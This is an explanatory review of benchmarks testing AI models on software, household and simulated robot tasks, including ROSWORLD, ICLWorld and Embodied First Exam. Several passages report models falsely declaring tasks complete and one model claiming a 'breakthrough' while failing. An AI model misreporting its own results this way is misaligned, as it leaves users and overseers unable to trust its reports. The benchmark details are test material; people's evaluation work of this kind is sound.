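The rankings agreed well across models of widely varying ability, mainly because weak models did badly at everything. Among the stronger models, the ones a buyer would choose between, three of the four correlations were near zero or negative. GPT-3.5 Turbo came first in both databases and web shopping but tied for last at chores among the eight commercial models. GPT-4o mini was the best of the nine models at web tasks and seventh at chores.

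This can't be blamed on the household setting, because phone and web scores, which both come from screen tasks, also have a correlation of only 0.05 among the same seven models. With so few models, all the figures in the right-hand column are very uncertain. The scores themselves can also differ by very few tasks. In AgentBench, a model that scores 20% at chores has completed two more chores than one that scores 16%.

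### Recipes on the web, cooking in the kitchen

In *Embodied Web Agents*, Hong, Sun and colleagues (2025) built tasks that each combine websites with simulated surroundings. In the largest group, 911 cooking tasks, the agent finds a recipe on a website, switches to a simulated kitchen to carry out a step, and returns to the website for the next one. In 144 navigation tasks it gets directions from an online map and follows them through street photographs. Hong and colleagues scored the web and simulated parts separately.

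| Model | Cooking: web part | Cooking: kitchen part | Navigation: web part | Navigation: street part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (GPT-4o mini for navigation) | 59.7% | 8.7% | 69.4% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.7% | 6.1% | 67.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 28.7% | 2.2% | 57.6% | 31.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 10.6% | 0.9% | 38.9% | 23.6% |
| Humans | 100% | 77.1% | 92.4% | 91.0% |

The four models rank in the same order in every column. This is weaker evidence that rankings transfer than it looks, because there are few models, they are far apart in ability, and the halves depend on each other, since an agent that never reaches the end of the recipe is unlikely to finish the dish. When Hong and colleagues replaced the pictures with text descriptions, Gemini overtook GPT-4o on the web part (62.2% against 57.1%) but stayed behind it in the kitchen.

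Scores fall sharply from the website parts to the kitchen parts. Some of the drop must come from the kitchen work being harder in itself, since humans also scored 23 points lower there. Poor visual perception doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-4o completed only 10.5% of the kitchen parts even when it received an exact text description of the scene. Movement wasn't the main difficulty either, since the agent could teleport to an object and slice or cook it with one command.

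Hong and colleagues attribute two-thirds of GPT-4o's cooking failures to trouble moving between the two environments, and conclude that combining them is the bottleneck. In 23.6% of failures, the agent kept repeating irrelevant actions in the kitchen and never went back to read the next step. In 13.2%, it clicked through the recipe without cooking anything. But an agent may also repeat useless actions because it is bad at working in kitchens, so the percentages don't cleanly separate the two explanations.

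### Large actions and small ones

In all the tests described so far, one command could accomplish a lot. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies how much each command does. Its 1,128 tasks fall into four groups, two with high-level actions and two with low-level ones. A high-level action, such as "find a hand towel", stands for a sequence of low-level actions. A low-level action is a shift or rotation that a robot can execute directly, such as moving forward 10 cm. For a robot arm, it consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in orientation, and one to open or close the gripper.

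Yang and colleagues tested 19 models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores below are weak evidence of what current models can do.

| Model | Chores in ALFRED (high-level) | Chores in Habitat (high-level) | Navigation (low-level) | Robot arm (low-level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 68.0% | 44.7% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3% | 56.3% | 24.3% | 21.1% |
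| GPT-4o without pictures | 58.0% | 56.0% | 17.4% | 16.2% |

No model scored above 28.9% with the robot arm, even though the harness drew boxes around the objects and supplied their estimated positions. The difficulty of navigation varied more from model to model. GPT-4o did about as well at navigation as at the household tasks, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ranked second among the seven commercial models in ALFRED, ranked last among them in navigation.

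The bottom row shows that without pictures, GPT-4o did the high-level chores about as well as with them, but its navigation score fell by 40 points. A model could do the chores without looking because the list of permitted actions named the objects, and after each action the simulator reported in words whether it had worked and often why not. A high score on such a test therefore shows much the same ability as a high score on text ALFWorld, and isn't independent evidence that a model can control a body.

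### Sitting down

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project from Meta and several universities, has the model choose small actions but removes most of the difficulty of carrying them out. The model controls a simulated human body in a furnished house. Every half-second, it receives one picture from the body's viewpoint and a written record of recent steps. It then chooses one of eight skills and the numerical settings for it, such as the angle to turn or the height to sit at. A pretrained policy turns this choice into half a second of whole-body motion. The body can't pass through walls and can knock over a vase, but it can't lose its balance.

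To sit on a sofa, the model has to find it, walk up to it, turn its back to it, and lower the body at the right spot, because there is no "sit on the sofa" command. The benchmark has 1,218 episodes in 41 houses, and 597 end with sitting on a bed, couch or toilet. The model must stop within 20 cm of the target to pass the reaching stage, and with the hips touching it to pass the last stage.

| Model | Found the target | Reached it | Sat on it (597 episodes) |
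|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4.8 | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |

None of the other five models sat down successfully in more than 3.5% of episodes. The models also rank differently here than on some software tests. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 14 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but here a Gemini 3.1 model and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, both did far better than GPT-5.5.

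The models usually recognised the target once it was in view, but they had trouble judging where the body stood. Across all nine models, 726 sitting episodes reached the seat, and 513 of these still failed. In 58% of those failures, the model tried to sit but lowered the body without touching any surface. In another 14% it sat on the wrong object or the floor, and in 19% it stood in front of the seat and never tried to sit. BUTLER didn't face this problem, because its map gave the controller a position to stand in.

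The harness made a large difference. Before some skills, including walking and stopping, it prompts the model with a few short questions about the current picture, such as whether the path is clear or the body has arrived. In a trial of 100 episodes with Gemma 4 31B, removing these checks cut the share of targets reached from 27% to 2%, and the model no longer sat down successfully.

Siyao and colleagues conclude that current models lack "embodied self-awareness", a running sense of where their body is and what it has just done. They acknowledge, however, that the cause could instead be the lack of any signal for posture or touch. A person backing onto a chair can't see it but feels the seat against their legs, whereas the models lost sight of the seat when they turned round and couldn't feel it. To test this explanation, one could report contacts and joint positions to the same models in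 text and see how many of the failures disappear.

Siyao and colleagues also used the models as released, with no training in controlling this body, so the 16.8% doesn't indicate how well a model could do after practice. The figure depends on the available skills too. A single command for "back up until you touch the seat" would turn many of the failures into successes. Coding agents, which other researchers tried on household simulators in 2026, can write such a routine themselves if they receive the signals it needs.

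## The same desktop task done by software input and by a robot

ROSWORLD, published by Ma and colleagues in November 2026, tests each model twice on the same goals with the same verifiers, once as a software agent and once with a robot. Only how the model sees and operates the computer changes, so if it does worse with the robot, the reason can't be a harder goal or a stricter verifier.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, illustrates OSWorld with a task in which a user has a slide presentation open and asks the agent to duplicate the last two slides. A software agent sends its clicks and keystrokes as code, while a robot has to read the slides on a monitor, find the right keys and press them far enough to register.

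### A simulated desk with a working computer

The desk, robot, keyboard and mouse exist only in a physics simulator, which computes their motion 480 times per second. The computer is a working virtual machine, and its live screen appears on the simulated monitor. When the robot pushes a key, the simulator passes the key press to the virtual machine, and the next camera image shows the result.

Each key sits on a spring and registers a press from any part of the robot, so a forearm resting on the keyboard also types. The mouse reports movement only while it is within 3 mm of the desk and tilted by less than 25 degrees.

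Ma and colleagues tried two robots. The first is a single Franka arm, common in research laboratories, with a rigid probe at the end. The second has two Franka arms, each with a hand that has six driven joints. With two hands, it can hold Ctrl while pressing S, or hold down a mouse button while dragging.

One camera shows the workstation from the front, with the screen at an angle, and the other shows the keyboard and mouse from above. The robot sometimes blocks the view. The model can use the cameras' calibration to convert a point in an image into a position in the room, but it doesn't receive the positions of the keys. To press F5, it has to find the key in an image, calculate its position, compare that with the position of the probe's tip, and command a movement.

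The model replies in JSON, a structured text format. Each reply gives a short reason and then the motions, specifying the distance and rotation of the tool along three axes and the duration of each motion. A standard controller calculates the joint angles, but the model chooses where to touch and when to let go. This is direct control, in which the model chooses each movement after receiving the latest observation, without a pretrained policy in between.

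The software agent and the robot agent each get up to 100 replies per episode. For the robot, a badly formed reply counts towards this limit even though it produces no movement. Each reply covers at most two seconds of motion, so the robot moves for at most 200 seconds in an episode.

The simulated physics stops while the model generates its next action, but the computer keeps running. If the robot were holding down a key during this pause, the computer might register a key held for minutes and fill the document with one letter. The program linking the simulation to the computer therefore stores each keystroke until the robot releases the key, then replays it with its simulated timing. The model can observe the effect of a key press only after the release.

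### Five models on 40 tasks

The tasks include four from each of ten groups, such as a web browser, an image editor, spreadsheets, email and a code editor. Each of the five models, at its maximum reasoning setting, attempted every task once with each body, for a total of 400 robot episodes. The last two columns count the tasks that a model completed both on the desktop and with the robot.

| Model | Desktop | Probe | Hands | Desktop and probe | Desktop and hands |
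|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 39 | 23 | 28 | 22 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31–39 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 31–39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 31–39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five (of 200) | 185 | 49 | 47 | 48 | 47 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash completed a total of 107 desktop tasks. One completed 31, and the other two completed at least 37 each.

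Ma and colleagues summarise the loss with a measure called retention, the share of a model's desktop successes that it repeats with the robot. Let sᴺₜ be the model's score on task t on the desktop and sᴾₜ its score with the robot, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Then

R = Σₜ 1[sᴺₜ = 1 and sᴾₜ = 1] / Σₜ 1[sᴺₜ = 1].

Astra's retention is 22/39 (56%) with the probe and 28/39 (72%) with the hands. Opus 5.5's retention is 28% with the probe and 8% with the hands. Across all five models, retention is 48/185 (25.9%) with the probe and 47/185 (25.4%) with the hands.

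The two pooled figures are nearly equal only because opposite changes cancel out. With hands instead of a probe, Astra kept six more of its desktop successes, Sol kept one more and Opus kept eight fewer. Extra fingers help or hinder a model depending on whether it can keep track of them. Astra's gain could still be due to chance. It completed eight tasks only with the hands and three only with the probe, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five.

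Of the 96 robot successes, 95 were on tasks that the same model had also completed on the desktop. The exception was Astra's, which used the probe to complete the one task it had failed in software. A model may well have to be able to do a task in software before it can do it with a robot, but these results hardly test this, because only 15 of the 200 desktop attempts failed. If the 49 probe successes had been spread over the tasks at random, only about one to four would have fallen on a task that the same model had failed on the desktop. A proper test would need tasks that the models often fail in software.

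With the robot, the models also tended to complete the same tasks as each other. Astra completed 31 of the 40 tasks with at least one of the two bodies, and the other four models completed only one task that Astra did not. No model completed the remaining eight. With the probe, no model completed a task involving several applications, but Astra completed two such tasks with the hands.

### Equal on the desktop, far apart at the keyboard

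The models' level of performance did not transfer from software input to robots here. Even with the better of its two robot bodies, the best model failed more than a quarter of the tasks it had completed in software. Two models that had completed at least 31 tasks in software completed none with either body.

Ranking is harder to judge because four of the five models are within two tasks of one another on the desktop, so a rank correlation calculated from those scores would mostly reflect chance. The useful comparison is between Astra and Opus 5.5, which both completed 39 desktop tasks. Astra completed twice as many tasks as Opus with the probe and nine times as many with the hands. These differences are too large to attribute to chance, so a buyer who had only the desktop scores could not have known which model to use for the robot.

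Astra's lead on the robot task may come from better spatial reasoning, which a desktop task seldom requires. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes its unusual skill at 3D modelling and an OpenAI employee's demonstration in which it painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. But the lead may depend on the robot set-up, since the same two models' robot scores differ by no more than four percentage points in *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark with different tasks.

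The models ranked in the same order with both robot bodies: Astra, Sol, Opus, and then two models with no successes. This suggests that rankings may transfer more easily between robot bodies than from software to a robot, although Sol's lead over Opus with the probe (15 tasks against 11) could be due to chance.

The experiment can't show whether improvement from one model generation to the next transfers between software and robots, because it doesn't include two generations of the same line of models. Its tasks would also be a poor choice for testing this, since a successor to GPT-6 Astra could gain at most one task on the desktop but many more with the robot. On 16 tasks with physical two-armed robots, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% in November 2026, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The robot columns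 for GPT-6 Astra are therefore already a poor guide to what OpenAI's newest model can do.

### From the mouse to the keyboard

Ma and colleagues compared each robot run with the same model's desktop run to find out where the robot runs went wrong. They compared the runs operation by operation, where an operation is a step such as opening the Format menu. Two language models labelled the runs and agreed on 77% of the task labels, and checks by hand confirmed 29 of 32. One labeller, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models under test, but the counts barely change without it.

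About half of the robot runs got far enough to compare with the desktop runs. Of these, 65 of the 98 runs with the probe and 75 of the 102 with the hands followed the desktop plan, but usually with different inputs. The mouse accounted for 43% of the models' input calls on the desktop, but only about 5% of the inputs that reached the computer with the probe and 6% with the hands. The most common change was replacing a mouse click with keys, such as opening a menu from the keyboard.

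The robot's preference for keyboard shortcuts was a sensible adaptation. The simulated mouse has a resolution of 800 counts per inch, or about 31 per millimetre. If each count moves the pointer by one pixel, a slip of one millimetre can miss a small toolbar button. A key is more than ten millimetres wide and stays in place when the robot touches it. A software agent can click as easily as it can press a key, so it has less reason to prefer shortcuts.

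The two bodies differed in their use of key combinations, such as Ctrl+S. The models mostly recognised that the probe can't press these, and they looked for single keys that would do the same job. They tried only 4 of the 80 combinations that they reached on the desktop route, and none worked. With the hands, they tried 88 of 120 combinations and entered 81 successfully, but they still didn't go back to using the mouse.

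### Missed keys and stray forearms

The plans mostly still worked when a robot did the task, so the main losses must have come from carrying them out. Ma and colleagues used what the simulated devices recorded to classify nearly 23,000 attempts to press a key or use the mouse.

The most common failure for every model was a miss, an attempt after which the computer received nothing. The two GPT models missed in 27–32% of attempts and the other three in 40–70%. With the probe, the tip hadn't touched anything in 4,509 of the 5,365 misses. With the hands, a finger more often landed between two keys or on the keyboard's case. Some misses were very close. In one, the probe pushed F1 down by 1.4 mm, but the key needed 2 mm to register.

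Wrong keys were less frequent. They made up 4–7% of attempts for the GPT models with either body. For Opus the share rose from 3% with the probe to 9% with the hands, and for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash it reached 15–19% with the hands. The robot also held keys down so long that the computer repeated them, more often with the hands than with the probe. In another 5–15% of attempts the right key registered but did something unexpected, because the cursor was in the wrong place or the wrong window was active.

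The two weakest models also lost track of the rest of the body. When they used the probe, the arm or the probe's shaft struck 29–34% of the keys they pressed, compared with at most 2% for the other three models. In one step, GLM-5.3-Flash moved the tip of the probe while the forearm lay across the keyboard and pressed keys 35 times, and in the same reply it reported a "breakthrough" in tracking the arm. Siyao and colleagues' models had similar trouble when they lowered a simulated human body next to the sofa, but those models received no touch signal. The models here did receive contact forces, so a missing sense of touch can't be the whole explanation.

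Of the 304 failed episodes, 239 ran out of replies. Models gave up in 28 and wrongly declared success in 15. The other 22 ended when the model reached its reasoning length limit or refused on safety grounds. In six of the ten false declarations that researchers examined, the model had made a change on screen but never saved or exported it.

A robot may need more than 100 replies. Astra's desktop successes took a median of 8 replies and at most 18, while its successes with either robot body took a median of 33.

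| Replies allowed | Astra's successes with the probe | Astra's successes with the hands |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 | 20 |
| 80 | 21 | 26 |
| 100 | 23 | 28 |

The counts were still rising slowly at the limit, so a larger budget would probably have added a few completed tasks, but it wouldn't have prevented most of the failures. In 217 of the 239 episodes that reached the limit, the model hadn't completed any new operation from its desktop plan during the last 20 replies. It often pressed at the same target and missed again. Such repeats made up 7–13% of the final attempts for the GPT models but 53–77% for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash.

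### Forty inputs in a row

A robot needs far more separate inputs than a software agent for the same task. A software agent can type a 12-letter file name with one call, while a robot has to press 12 keys. If the agent can't correct a mistake, Wang and colleagues' formula for a task without checks gives a probability of p⁴⁰ that 40 independent inputs all succeed, where p is the probability that each input works.

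| Reliability of each input | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 95% | 13% |

A drop in reliability from 99.9% to 99% per input would be hard to notice in a demonstration of single key presses, but it reduces the number of completed tasks by almost a third. To finish nine in ten of these tasks, an agent needs a reliability of about 99.7% per input.

The robots were much less reliable than any figure in the table. Even counting only misses as failures, about 70% of the GPT models' attempts registered. At that rate, the chance of 40 attempts in a row all registering is 0.7⁴⁰, or less than one in a million. Yet Astra completed 28 of 40 tasks with the hands, so it must have recovered from most of its errors.

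An agent could recover from a miss by pressing again, because a miss leaves the computer unchanged. If a miss only requires another attempt, and each attempt registers with probability p, then 40 inputs take 40/p attempts on average. That is 57 attempts when 70% register and 133 when 30% do, as for the model that missed most often. If each attempt takes one reply, 57 attempts fit within a limit of 100 replies and 133 don't. An agent with poor aim can then fail by running out of replies, which is how most of the failed episodes ended.

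Pressing a wrong key is worse than missing, because the agent has to notice the mistake, work out what it changed and undo it, all through the same unreliable keyboard. Assuming that attempts are independent also overstates how well the weaker models would do. A model that has misjudged the position of F10 by a centimetre and doesn't revise its estimate will keep missing, however many attempts it is allowed.

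### Easy tasks and a single way of moving

Ma and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that leading models already do well in software. This makes failures with the robot easier to interpret, because in most cases the model evidently knew what to do. But it also pushes the desktop scores towards the maximum, so the results are of little use for ranking the models. The 185 successes in 200 attempts don't measure how good these models are at desktop work in general. With harder tasks, some of the robot failures would come from bad plans, and retention could be higher or lower.

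The experiment also changes both how the model sees the screen and how it acts. The software agent gets a clean screenshot, while the robot's model sees the screen at an angle, sometimes with an arm in front of it. The large number of misses suggests that acting was the bigger problem, but a model may also miss a key because it misjudged the key's position in the image. A third condition, in which the model looks through the cameras but sends its input by software, would separate errors in reading the screen from errors in operating the devices.

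The whole setup is simulated, so the robot never has to cope with a worn joint, a slipping keyboard or a misaligned camera. The same models, using the same controls, would probably score lower on a physical copy of the workstation.

Different controls could raise the scores considerably. Anthropic tested several control methods and found that how well a model operates a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Someone who wanted a robot to type would probably give it a map of the keys and a routine for pressing each one, so that the language model only had to name the key. Most of the misses would then disappear, and the robot's model would be doing nearly the same job as the software agent. The retention of about 26% comes from five models that had to find and press every key themselves, so it is little guide to how they would do with a controller that handles the pressing.

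## Following a new rule on a computer and with a robot

ROSWORLD kept the tasks the same and changed how the model operated the computer. *ICLWorld*, which a group at Tsinghua University published the same month, gives a model the same kind of graphical interface for computer work and for controlling a robot, but the tasks differ. Every task has a rule that the model can't know beforehand and must learn from a text or a video. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns from its input without any change to its parameters.

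### One goal and three conflicting rules

The benchmark has 110 computer tasks (75 in web applications and 35 on a desktop) and 50 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot at a table. Each task has three versions of its rule, A, B and C. All three share the same goal and starting situation but require different results, so a model that acts out of habit can satisfy at most one.

In one computer task, the model must tidy up three song titles in a music library. Rule A requires all capital letters, rule B requires all lowercase letters, and rule C requires a capital only for the last letter, so "Harbour" becomes "harbouR". The model receives a screenshot and uses clicks and typing, as a person would. When it signals that the task is complete, a program checks the titles in the library's records.

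In one robot task, the model must load four blocks into a box with 2×2 cells. Rule A sets the order red, yellow, blue, green, and rule C sets green, blue, yellow, red. The screen shows a control panel with pictures from a camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist. The model presses buttons that move or turn an arm by a chosen amount or work its gripper. After the model commits a short sequence of these actions, the panel shows new pictures and whether each movement succeeded. The simulation pauses while the model decides. The panel gives the positions of the grippers but not of the blocks, so the model has to find the blocks in the pictures.

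GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the rule for this task and started with the right block, but the block didn't settle into its cell. The model tried several times to grip it again, then stopped and reported that it couldn't correct the block's position.

The model receives each rule either as a written description or as a video in which a person applies the rule without stating it. For the robot tasks, the person in the video moves real objects by hand. As a control, three models received the goal without the rule on a subset of 37 computer and 17 robot tasks. They completed 3–8% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The few successes were lucky guesses. For example, one model had to open a safe cell in Minesweeper and chose the first one in reading order, which happened to be what the rule required.

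The researchers also used three levels of difference between the test and the demonstration. In Replay, the model faces the situation from the video. In Resample, it gets a new instance, such as different songs. In Relocate, it moves to an unfamiliar application with the same functions, or to a different robot arm and table.

On 13 computer tasks with rules shown on video, the four weaker models' scores fell from 85% at Replay to 46% at Resample, so these models had probably copied much of what they saw. The two strongest models' scores fell only from 100% to 88%, and these models did about as well in unfamiliar applications as in familiar ones. The robot results at these levels come from 14 to 17 tasks each, too few to support a similar conclusion.

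### Two strong models and four that change places

The main experiment tested six models on all 160 tasks with rule version C.

| Model | Computer, text rule | Computer, video rule | Robot, text rule | Robot, video rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 77.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
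| Kimi K3 | 28.2% | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

Averaged over text and video, Opus 5.5 completed about 82% of the computer tasks and 27% of the robot tasks, while Astra completed 76% and 26%, so the level of performance doesn't transfer from the computer to the robot. The computer scores also depend on the rule version. With video rules on the smaller set of 37 computer tasks, Astra completed 76% under version C but only 49% under each of the other two versions. It completed 38% of the tasks under all three versions.

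The ranking transfers partly between the two domains. Opus and Astra lead by a wide margin in both, but the order of the other four models changes. With text rules, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is last on computers and third with the robot, while GLM-5.3-Flash is third on computers and completes no robot task. The rank correlation between the domains is 0.55 with text rules and 0.81 with video rules. Among the four weaker models alone, it is −0.63 with text rules and 0.40 with video rules, but four models are too few to establish much.

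DeepSeek's higher rank with the robot depends on only six completed tasks out of 50 with text rules, where Qwen completed three and GLM none. With video rules, DeepSeek completed only two. Its last place on computers is also partly due to version C, which was its hardest. On the smaller set with video rules, DeepSeek completed 8% of computer tasks under version C but 30% under version A, the same as GLM. Over all three versions, DeepSeek and GLM each completed 3 of 51 robot runs.

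DeepSeek did better than Qwen's Max model in two other simulated robot tests, which makes the crossing more credible. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had models carry out 35 science experiments with a robot arm. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included 182 object-handling tasks in a broader comparison of ten models. A third study, *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covered 48 scenes and tested only the two strongest of these models.

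| Model | New rules (average of text and video) | Science experiments | Handling objects (182 tasks) | Handling objects (48 scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27% | 41.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26% | 35.7% | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8% | 8.6% | 20.9% | – |
| Qwen-Max | 6% | 2.9% | 9.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 8.6% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1% | 0.0% | – | – |

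The two strongest models far outperform the rest wherever researchers tested both groups. Which of the two comes first depends on the test, and Astra's lead over Opus at ROSWORLD's keyboard was unusually large. Astra's success rate ranges from 26% to 77% across tests that differ in both their tasks and the tools they give the model, so no single figure describes how good a model is with a robot.

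### Stating a rule and carrying it out

Before the model acted, *ICLWorld* asked it a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate branch of the conversation, so the answer couldn't influence the run. With video rules and all three versions, Astra answered 50 of 51 robot questions correctly (98%) but completed only 10 of the 51 runs (20%). On computers it answered 97% correctly and completed 58%. The gap between knowing the rule and finishing the task was about twice as large with the robot as on computers.

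The answers to the question showed that Astra seldom failed because it had misunderstood the rule, but they did not predict success. GLM answered every robot question correctly, which was slightly better than Astra, but completed only 6% of the runs, which was much worse. The questions tested only the rule, and a model that knows the green block goes first can still misjudge where the block is.

Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for something similar in software. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* applies it to models that write down a correct algorithm but make mistakes when they work through it themselves. The mistakes disappear if an ordinary program runs the algorithm. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a study of long business decisions, uses the term for models that state the right diagnosis and then act against it.

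The robot gap seems to have a different cause, at least for Astra. The model with the 2×2 box tried to do the right thing but couldn't place a block accurately, so it wasn't acting against what it knew. Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, so it evidently recognised that it hadn't succeeded. Opus gave up in 44% and declared the task complete in the other 56%, so it often misjudged the result as well. For both models, about 85% of failed robot runs earned no partial credit, so most failures came before the first milestone that the verifier counts.

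In Gao and colleagues' simulated laboratory, the model receives a goal, such as finding the concentration of an acid, and has to choose a method, operate the equipment with the arm, and read the instruments through cameras. To test the cause directly, the researchers took over one part of this work at a time in five of the experiments.

| What the researchers supplied | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
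|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| The method and formulas | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| The physical operations | 90% | 80% | 70% |

A written method didn't help, but success rose by 70 to 80 points when software carried out the operations. The sample was only five experiments, though the effect is very large. In another test, the models received the instrument readings as text, which reduced 27 experiments to pure calculation, and all three got 96–100% right. They would have scored about the same on a written physics exam of this kind. With the robot, Astra completed 36% of the full set of 35 experiments and the other two completed 9% each.

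Scores on harder questions don't necessarily predict action any better. Huang and colleagues asked models about distances, directions and viewpoints in pictures. Qwen-Max got 68.9% right and Astra 69.4%, but Qwen-Max completed only 9.3% of the robot handling tasks, while Astra completed 41.8%. *VABench* (2026) similarly found that models could locate a target well and still fail to act on it precisely.

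Even questions about what an agent saw on its way can be poor evidence that it went anywhere. In Garg, Pandey and colleagues' *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), an agent moves through a simulated house towards an object and then answers questions about a reference route. A small model with 4 billion parameters reached none of its 200 targets but answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. The same model scored 45.4% without any pictures, while random guessing would give about 33%. The wording of a question, the name of a room or the answer choices often gave enough away. (The test also stopped any agent that didn't change position for eight steps, even if it was looking around, so the zero partly reflects the harness.)

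Question-answering tests can therefore show that a model lacks knowledge a task requires, or help rule out ignorance as the reason for a failure, but they are weak evidence that the model can act. In *ICLWorld*, the control without a rule is stronger evidence than the questions that knowing the rule is necessary, because there were too few wrong answers to learn much about what happens after one.

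The opposite gap also exists. Li and colleagues tested pretrained policies by keeping a scene fixed and changing which object the instruction named. Ten policies chose the named object under every instruction in only 3.9% of scenes, fewer than the 16% expected from picking at random. An agent based on GPT-6 did so in 88%. Yet nine of the ten policies could reliably complete at least nine of the ten related training tasks. The policies had learned to move but mostly reached for the same object whatever the instruction said. An evaluation with one instruction per scene could have counted this as following the instruction.

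### Harder tasks or a harder body

*ICLWorld* argues that the physical world causes the gap between the domains, because the model, the interface and the design of the rules stay the same. The tasks also differ, though, and renaming three songs may be easier than packing a box for people as well as models. The drop from 82% to 27% therefore combines the effects of having a body and doing a different task.

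The benchmark's difficulty grades do little to separate the two. An easy computer task means applying the rule to several items within one application, while an easy robot task means a simple manipulation. A hard computer task spans several applications, and a hard robot task requires fine manipulation or a long series of steps. The researchers defined the grades separately for each domain, so an easy task in one may be harder than an easy task in the other. Even within the robot domain, the grades don't order the tasks well. With text rules, Opus completed 2 of the 7 easy tasks and 11 of the 19 medium ones.

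Hard tasks make up 48% of the robot set but only 34% of the computer set, which could account for part of the gap. This is a minor factor, because if the robot set had the same mix of grades as the computer set, Opus's score with text rules would rise only from 26% to about 29%, and Astra's from 24% to about 32%.

Before releasing the benchmark, the researchers had a person complete every version of every task through the same interface. This rules out the possibility that some robot tasks were impossible or that their verifiers rejected correct solutions. It also shows that the cameras and buttons give enough information and control to complete the tasks. But a person may have needed one minute for the songs and an hour, or several attempts, for the blocks. Human completion times and failure rates would make the comparison fairer by identifying computer and robot tasks that people find equally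 demanding.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents*, a survey by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), provides a way to describe what else changes between the domains. It compares computer use and robot use by five functions that an agent performs in both: perceiving the current state, anticipating what an action would do, planning, acting, and verifying the result (PAPAV). A mouse click and an arm movement both count as acting.

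The survey also names five constraints on physical agents: they see only part of their surroundings, their mistakes can have lasting effects, they act under time pressure, their outcomes are hard to confirm, and they can't fully simulate what their actions will do. The robot in *ICLWorld* isn't under time pressure, because its simulation waits for the model to respond.

PAPAV is a set of categories, and the survey ran no models, so it can't show how much each function contributes to the gap. Most existing benchmarks can't either. Of the 64 that Chen and colleagues examined, 55 explicitly test acting, but only five test anticipation and three test whether the agent can judge its own success. The rest reflect these last two abilities only in an overall score. Chen and colleagues also warn that raw scores are hard to compare across benchmarks with different tasks, interfaces and environments.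 This applies to the two halves of *ICLWorld* because their tasks differ.

Experiments that keep the task fixed give better evidence that the body matters, as ROSWORLD did with its desktop goals and Gao and colleagues did when software took over the arm's work. A similar experiment here could add a button to the robot's control panel that puts a chosen block into a chosen cell. If Astra then packed the box about as reliably as it renames songs, most of its difficulty with packing would come from moving the blocks.

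## Coding agents on simulated robots, with and without real-world limits

Coding agents usually have exact information and a chance to undo mistakes, while robots seldom have either. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such limits matter by giving coding agents the same robot tasks with and without them.

The exam, released in November 2026, contains 1,156 tasks on 47 simulated robots, including single arms, humanoids, four-legged robots and flying robots. The tasks range from untying a knot to playing a badminton match. Of the 35 groups of tasks, called suites, 26 are adapted from existing benchmarks and nine are new. The agents are general coding agents, such as GPT-6 Astra in Codex, with no changes for robotics. They run in Harbor, the software behind Terminal-Bench, where they can write programs, install packages and decide how to control the robot.

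### Three sets of rules for one task

Each task comes in up to three settings, which have the same starting scene, success condition and time limit but differ in what the agent can access.

| | Privileged | Standard | Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | The simulator's full state, including the exact position of every object | Joint readings and camera images with depth | As in Standard |
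| Resets | Unlimited | None, except in nine suites that allow 3 to 50 | As in Standard |
| While the agent thinks | Nothing moves | Nothing moves | The simulation keeps running, slowed down for some tasks |
| What the verifier grades | Recorded motions or a program, which it runs in a fresh simulator | The live attempt | The live attempt |

The last row matters as much as the others because, in the Privileged Setting, the agent can practice and then submit only its best version, so its earlier failures don't count.

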